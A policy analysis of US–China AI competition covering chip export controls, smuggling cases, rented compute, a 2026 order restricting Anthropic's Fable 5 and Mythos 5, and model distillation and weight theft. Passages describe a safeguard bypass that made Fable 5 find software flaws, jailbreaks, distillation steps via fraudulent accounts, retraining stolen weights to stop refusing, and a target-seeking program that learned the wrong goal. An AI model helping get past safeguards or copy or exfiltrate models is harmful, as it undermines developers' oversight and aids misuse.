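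The value of a lead in models depends on how quickly each military can field them. Suppose the United States has a new model 12 months before China but needs 30 months to field a system that uses it, while China needs 18. Both would field their systems at the same time. If they were equally fast, the United States would keep its 12-month lead. According to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*, CSET researchers believe the PLA is betting on incremental gains and "not waiting for AI breakthroughs", while American procurement has long moved at a "glacial pace". If they are right, faster procurement could be worth as much to the United States as another year's lead in models.

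Commanders also have to trust the systems. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) cites the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three allied airmen. Engineers could trace such failures through the software's written rules, but a neural network has no comparable rules to inspect. CNAS also distinguishes unreliable systems from misaligned ones, which have learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right-hand end. Making the program more capable would not have corrected its goal. A targeting system could likewise learn the wrong goal, pass every peacetime test, and then face many situations in war that nobody had tested.

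An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians, so he expects operators to remain for some time. Azhnyuk argues instead that an army which insists on human decisions will lose to one whose machines decide in microseconds. The Pentagon leans towards Azhnyuk's view, and its January 2026 strategy accepts imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. The PLA may be tempted to hand decisions to machines because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement and hope that AI will make up for it.

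### What an embargo could delay

Losing a war over Taiwan would be a grave harm, and losing a nuclear deterrent would be worse. However, withholding frontier models would do little to stop a rival from building the kinds of drones and image-recognition systems that armies already use, because it can build them with small models, cheap computers and good data.

Defence won't always be cheaper in this area. Cheap jamming works less well against drones that steer themselves, so defenders have to shoot more of them down. Hiding from better surveillance is more promising, and Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington invest in deception and in ways to blind Chinese sensors. Decoys can fool an analyst using either an old or a new model, though a better model might detect more of them. An army facing China would need all of these defences even if the embargo on frontier models worked perfectly.

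A short lead could matter most in command software, because a new model can go straight into a platform that already works. But Chinese open-weight models can already do some command tasks, and the lead may be shrinking. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) no longer accepts that Chinese models are safely six months behind in critical areas of national security, although its main evidence is about hacking.

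The best military argument for broad denial is weapons design. If frontier models made research on missiles, sensors or materials much faster, a lead of 12 to 24 months could produce better weapons several years later, and a rival couldn't catch up just by downloading a model. Public evidence for this is thin so far. Cheung and Lau mention a senior Chinese aircraft designer who said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek and that it might provide new methods for aeronautical research, but his statement doesn't show that the model has led to a better fighter.

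## Whether computing power can be withheld

Broad denial aims for a lead of a year or more, and most of that lead would have to come from chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners at each layer of the AI industry. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials, ahead in energy and level in AI models, and the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so a government has some chance of controlling who gets them.

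### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

Machines that print circuits can make finer lines with shorter wavelengths of light. Extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best deep ultraviolet machines use 193. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet machines, and it has never had permission to sell one to China. A factory with deep ultraviolet machines can still print fine lines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and ruins more chips.

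The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the controls on tools have held SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at the 7-nanometre generation, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC introduced in 2018. SMIC is trying to do more with the tools it has. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that it planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and was running pilot production of a 5-nanometre process on deep ultraviolet machines.

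An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, memory chips stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, none of them Chinese, make nearly all of it. The rule that restricted this memory in December 2024 also extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. Washington can therefore regulate chips that never enter the United States, on the grounds that foreign factories use American tools and designs.

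The factories are scarce too. Nvidia designs chips but pays TSMC to make them, and only Samsung and Intel have anything close to TSMC's most advanced processes. A Chinese company that designs a good chip may find no manufacturer allowed to make it.

On very generous assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei could produce 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei actually planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If those chips are about as powerful as the Council assumed, and Huawei makes few others, the figure for 2026 would be nearer 1.5 per cent.

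### Smuggling

The most direct way around the controls is to buy restricted chips in another company's name. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men over servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. They were its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be keeping them, while a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. At least $510 million worth was allegedly sent in a few weeks in spring 2025.

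Prosecutors say the group set out thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off labels and stick them on the replicas, while security cameras filmed them. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant.

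Assuming a chip costs roughly $40,000, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. That is more than DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025, but a small fraction of the millions that Dario Amodei thought the most powerful AI would need. Amodei also thought smugglers could hide a $1 billion trade but not a $100 billion one. The $1 billion figure now looks like an underestimate, though no known smuggling is anywhere near $100 billion.

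An even larger case may follow, involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys the controls, and Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that investigators have not established the diversion.

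The delay shows how slowly Commerce adds companies to its list. It had added no one since October 2025. It had also held off on listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, because the administration wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

### Renting abroad

Renting AI chips abroad was easier than smuggling them into China, and until November 2026 it appeared to be legal. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia became the world's third, fourth, fifth and eighth largest importers of AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Much of the demand came from Chinese companies. Tencent also reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, according to Miller in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*.

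ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of its compute in clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

These numbers are uncertain. In April ChinaTalk had estimated that more than a third of all Chinese compute was rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods to estimate the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, but its author was confident only that this was right to within a factor of ten. There is other evidence, though, that Chinese labs depend on foreign chips. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which could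 only have obtained such chips by renting them or buying smuggled ones.

The renting is also very concentrated. Epoch AI tracks overseas compute at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and about 94 per cent of it is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Inspectors should find these large buildings much more easily than servers in unmarked boxes.

### Licensed sales

The last route is for China to buy chips with American permission. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in December 2025 President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. These sales could have mattered more than all the smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026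 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, that advantage would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The range is wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, or how far developers would switch to the very short number format in which Nvidia's newest chips perform best.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived, at least at first. Jordamøn reports that Chinese customs officers received orders to block H200s in January 2026, the same month BIS eased its licensing policy. By April, Nvidia had recorded no revenue from H200 sales to China. Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as Chinese companies were already renting in total. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

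### The remote-access rule

New restrictions on renting computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries, including China. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

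TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Passing the threshold of 12 million therefore takes 758 H100s, as the National Law Review (2026) calculated, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

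To see how much training this allows, take 758 H100s running for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second:

758 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about a fortieth of 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold in the old AI Diffusion Rule. These chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of that size. A company could try renting 750 chips at each of forty sites, but it would need to link the sites to train one model, and BIS counts digitally linked sites as a single data centre.

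Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models could fit 47 systems of that size under the threshold, and would not need to link them. So the rule can do a lot to stop Chinese companies from training large models abroad, but much less to stop a hacking team from using a model that already exists.

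A company supplying servers to a data centre must also find out whether any of the data centre's customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. If the data centre won't or can't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The restrictions also cover intermediaries and models trained on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

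BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because someone might send them on to another country. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, with exceptions for approved companies. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to some Chinese customers, including phone makers.

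ChinaTalk estimates that for every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops, China's supply of frontier compute falls a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. On that basis, the six months in its headline would require BIS to stop about half of the renting. Several things could prevent this:

- Data centres inside the United States are outside the rule, so a Chinese company could move from Johor to Virginia.
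- Computing for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products that people see, needs no licence. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Somebody would have to check that these chips never train a language model.
- BIS will decide each application case by case, without published criteria.

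Enforcement also depends on the Commerce Department, which didn't want the role. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and Miller says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was among the officials who had resisted tighter controls.

### Doubts about legal authority

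The 2018 Act gives BIS power over exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that this power did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend its power to such services. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule.

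BIS tries to avoid this problem by regulating the hardware. If a data centre starts using its chips to serve Chinese customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even if nobody moves a chip. That argument is harder to apply to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers, because the use of their chips hasn't changed. They must still get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, but WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that the licence would lift.

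BIS also claims that its 2023 rules already covered chips bought for a data centre that gave most of its capacity to a Chinese company, and it urges offenders to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the claims about past arrangements "contestable", and a court might agree. But an operator in Johor will want Nvidia's next generation of chips, and BIS can threaten to refuse the export licences. Many operators will probably comply without challenging BIS in court.

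Congress could settle the question of authority, but had not done so by early December 2026. The Hindustan Times reported that lawmakers were considering new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a power for Congress to block individual export licences. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that they were weighing stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval. Any bill that fails to pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Until Congress acts, the administration can loosen the rule as easily as it tightened it, for instance in a trade deal.

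### How large the gap in compute could become

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) estimates the effects of two opposite policies. It compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever it is.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. The gap peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then shrinks. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. The gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027. What happens by 2030 depends heavily on how fast China increases its own chip production:

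| Gap in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a very large difference if Chinese factories do badly, but only a modest one if they do well. This suggests that controls on chipmaking tools matter at least as much as controls on chips. A policy that shut the Johor data centres but let SMIC buy better machines could leave a fivefold gap in 2030, the same as under the transactional policy with slow Chinese growth.

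Rhodium Group assumes in both scenarios that Washington first stops chip smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has never managed to do. It expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two, because Trump's advisers disagree and Beijing can retaliate. The gap in compute between the two countries also differs from the gap between their labs. American compute is divided among several competing labs and many millions of customers, so the Chinese government could narrow the gap for a single training run by giving most of its country's chips to one developer, but this would leave fewer for everyone else in China who needed them.

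### Whether denial speeds up Chinese self-reliance

The strongest objection to chip controls is that they create the industry they are meant to hold back. Jordamøn argues that Washington spent more than three years teaching Beijing not to rely on American chips, because Washington could withdraw access, restore it and withdraw it again. China launched a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in 2024, and Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese companies. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time but says they also created a separate Chinese industry beyond Western influence.

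This may be right about the past but still be a poor guide to what Washington should do now. When Trump offered to sell the H200, Beijing blocked it at customs. If China wants to replace American chips whatever the United States does, selling it more of them won't change that. The Hindustan Times article quotes Mike Kuiken, vice chair of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, as saying the Chinese have already decided to steal the technology, build it or both.

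Chinese companies don't share their government's preference on chips. They kept renting Nvidia's because these worked better for training, and each contract was business that Huawei didn't get. Ending the rentals pushes these companies towards Huawei, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang fears. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and each lab that switches helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

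But Huawei already sells fewer chips than Chinese companies want, because the controls on tools limit how many good ones its suppliers can make. More orders can't relieve that shortage quickly, though they could pay for more factories and research, which might matter a good deal after 2030. The Rhodium Group figures set a rough limit on the damage by 2030. If strict enforcement were the only reason Chinese production grew quickly instead of slowly, the gap that year would be fivefold, the same as if Washington had made deals and production had grown slowly. The controls would have gained nothing by then, at considerable cost, but the United States would be no worse off in compute.

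The shortage seems real in the near term. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who expects the gap between the company's major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas compute. Another developer, Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and may now need until 2027. In mid-November DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said compute shortages had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year, which means the old, leaky controls were already having some effect.

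The Moonshot estimate comes from one anonymous source and assumes a complete cut-off, which BIS may not achieve. Chinese companies are already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious Chinese ties. The effect will differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do, and calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. A successful V5 would be strong evidence that they can. Huawei would still have to make enough chips for other developers, and its largest known data centre, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest one in the United States.

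## Whether models can be withheld: access, copying and theft

A finished model is harder to keep from a rival than the chips that trained it, because one data centre can serve customers in most of the world and a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives. In June 2026, the United States tried for the first time to withhold a model that was already on public sale, and the attempt lasted eighteen days.

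### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing.

The White House was already uneasy about the partners. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organisations, which they approved, and then told them it had admitted about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name the additions, according to Washington Post reporting relayed in *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (The Asia Business Daily). One was a South Korean telecommunications company with suspected links to China. *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked. SK Telecom denies any ties to China.

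The order followed a separate dispute. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about this on Thursday 11 June. Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, and a source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

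The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks said it gave users a working cyber weapon and that Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known.

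Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested other models on the same material and that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight of the other models tested could do that too. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other researchers could repeat them. If the results are right, the order did not keep from China anything that the Amazon technique had exposed. Officials could still reasonably worry that someone who had bypassed the safeguards once would do so again and get something more harmful. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But that worry applies to every developer's safeguards,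 and the government restricted only Anthropic's models.

It is also unclear what assessment the government made. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

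Another explanation is that officials feared China already had access. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Nobody has said publicly which group it was or how it gained access, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter during the dispute. If the report is true, the order was a clumsy response, since closing the group's accounts would have interrupted its use of the model without cutting off anyone else.

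The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Secretary Howard Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, along with their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on the release of future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore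 the restrictions.

The order therefore did more to give the government influence over releases than to keep a capability from China. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, without any order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. More than a hundred security and technology executives complained in a letter that the order had taken the best models away from the defenders who fix software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

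The argument about one bypass reflects a disagreement about when to restrict a model at all. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two rules. The first restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something the adversary can't already get elsewhere. The second restricts any model with a dangerous capability, even if the adversary can already get that capability elsewhere. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the second rule, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do. But it would cover nearly every frontier model, and Fable 5 shows how it can impose large costs without denying a rival anything.

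### What export law can reach

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three ways Commerce could try to control a model. The law fits some of them much better than others.

| What the government controls | Whom the control affects | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone who receives a copy, including a lab's foreign staff | Good |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for certain information | Arguable |
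| Remote use of the model | Every foreign user | Poor |

Model weights are a file, so sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so an export control on them would mainly affect a lab's own foreign researchers. Rozenshtein points out that those researchers might include the people needed to repair the model's safeguards.

A model's answers are harder to classify. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer that explained to a foreign user how to build such software might therefore be an export of technology. This reading would support a ban on certain answers, but Commerce's letter named the models rather than particular answers. A developer also can't apply for a licence for an answer that doesn't exist yet. It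 would have to filter answers as the model generated them, using the same kind of safeguards that the two sides were arguing about.

Remote use of a model fits export-control law worst. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "deemed export" requires somebody to *release* technology or source code to a foreigner. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable user sends a question and gets text back without seeing the weights or the source code.

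The government could reply that access amounts to release, because a customer who collects enough answers can copy some of the model's abilities. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code before running it. With a lot of effort, an engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed-export rule still leaves object code out. If the rule doesn't treat sharing object code as a release, it is hard to see why it should treat access to a model as one just because the model might be copied. The comparison is strongest for foreigners inside the United States, because sending controlled object code abroad can still be an export.

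The letter's legal grounds were also narrower than its effect. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but required a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. It also relied on a power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies. Members of Congress asked whether Commerce, if it meant to apply such controls generally, would use public rulemaking and consult other agencies, as the statute requires (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

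The AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced classification for model weights would not have helped Commerce either, because it applied to copies of the weights and not to conversations with a model.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for the court to block. No court has therefore properly tested the theory that access is an export, and Commerce could use it again.

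Congress could give BIS clear power over remote access to AI models, so that it wouldn't have to rely on a legal theory. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate has not. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the bill, which mainly concerns rented chips, could also change how BIS interprets its powers over remote access to AI models. BIS could then restrict access by Chinese companies without cutting off everyone who isn't American, although developers would still have to find out who their customers are.

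### Foreign subsidiaries and resellers

A Chinese company can sign up for API access through a subsidiary in Singapore or Ireland. Anthropic's ban on majority Chinese-owned companies is meant to prevent this. The government's November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't cover it, because the rule regulates chips going to data centres abroad and an API customer buys only the model's answers.

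Whether an ownership rule covers a company depends on how the rule measures ownership. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of a holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Dublin. A rule based on control would cover the Dublin firm, because the parent controls it through the holding company. A rule that multiplies the shares and requires a majority would not, because the parent's share is only 36 per cent. A Chinese investor with 49 per cent and a friendly co-owner could escape both rules.

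A looser test, based on "ties" to China, catches more companies but is hard to apply consistently. Tom's Hardware reports that SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. Officials seem to have been concerned about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, had received Mythos at the same time. Excluding every company with this much business in China would rule out a good part of the world's electronics industry, including suppliers that American chip controls depend on.

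Resellers make the problem worse. A proxy service buys access in its own name and passes on its customers' questions, so the developer sees only the proxy. The service also sees every answer and could sell the answers as training data, which would let a Chinese developer train on Claude's work without opening an account. People also publish free collections of AI answers. Rules about who may use a model don't protect text that has already left the developer's servers.

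### What distillation can copy

Distillation over an API has four steps:

1. The copier writes a large set of questions or tasks, for example programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and stores the answers.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the "student", to produce the answers that are left.

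In the last step, the student predicts each word of the teacher's answer from the words before it. The training penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher wrote. The penalty is 2.3 at a probability of 10 per cent and 0.7 at 50 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this penalty. Over many thousands of examples, the student learns to break problems into steps, check its work and use tools as the teacher does.

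The method can be very efficient when the student model already has most of the knowledge it needs. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports that training much smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated using R1, made them considerably better at reasoning.

But a student can learn only from what the teacher writes. API customers normally don't see the probabilities the teacher gave to all the words it didn't choose, which would teach the student more. They also get no examples of work the teacher refuses to do, so if Fable 5 won't write exploits, a developer can't use it to teach a student to write them without getting past the safeguards. The student needs enough knowledge and capacity of its own to apply the skill to problems it hasn't seen.

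The most detailed accusation is in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, all Chinese, had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The shares were very unequal, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*:

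| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main interest |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Programming and combining tools |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use and programming |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for only about 1 per cent of the total.

If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. At $20 per million tokens, they would cost $640,000, which is very little for a frontier developer. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 450 times as many. So distillation can improve a model that somebody has already trained at great expense, but it doesn't remove the need for that training or for the chips to do it.

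The same figures show why developers find copying hard to notice. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, or 11 a day if spread over two months, which looks like ordinary customer use. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar questions or shared payment details.

Stopping distillation is still more promising than stopping a spy, because a copier needs a great many answers, while a hacking group may need only one account for a few hours. If Anthropic could close each account after 100 exchanges, the same campaign would need 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Distillation would still be possible, but it would be slower and more expensive.

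OpenAI made a similar complaint in February, telling the House committee on China that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). In a memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", but he named no companies. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* reports that the administration promised to share intelligence with American developers.

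Kratsios wrote that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). They can still appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and ASIS International reports that he also warned that copiers can strip out safeguards. If he is right, benchmark scores make distilled models look closer to the frontier than they are, which would hurt American sales more than it would help a Chinese hacking unit.

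Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how difficult it is to settle such a case from outside. Anthropic had accused Moonshot months before the model appeared, so there was good reason to suspect that Moonshot had trained it partly on Claude's answers. But published weights don't include a list of the training data. Even a model that imitates Claude's phrasing, or calls itself Claude, may have picked this up from text on the web. K3's failure to write complete browser exploits suggests that any copying did not transfer the most dangerous skill, though Moonshot could also have left that skill out for other reasons.

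The day before the memorandum, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the act would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them. A sanctioned Chinese developer could lose foreign customers and suppliers, which might deter the next campaign, but sanctions can't remove what a model has already learned. The government would also need better evidence than suspicious phrasing, and the best evidence is in the account records of American companies that compete with the accused.

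Whether the practice counts as theft is also disputed. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic accepts that the technique is legitimate but objects to fraudulent accounts and breaches of terms of service. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, prompted by unease about China's open models. Both accounts could be accurate, since a developer that breaks its contract can also be a competitor that causes unease.

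### Theft of weights and trade secrets

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including capabilities that safeguards block customers from using. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests.

Model weights are large files, which helps defenders somewhat. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy the file |
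|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A developer that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights has more time to notice a theft. Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025. The limits can't be too strict, because answers to customers also have to leave the machines. They also don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

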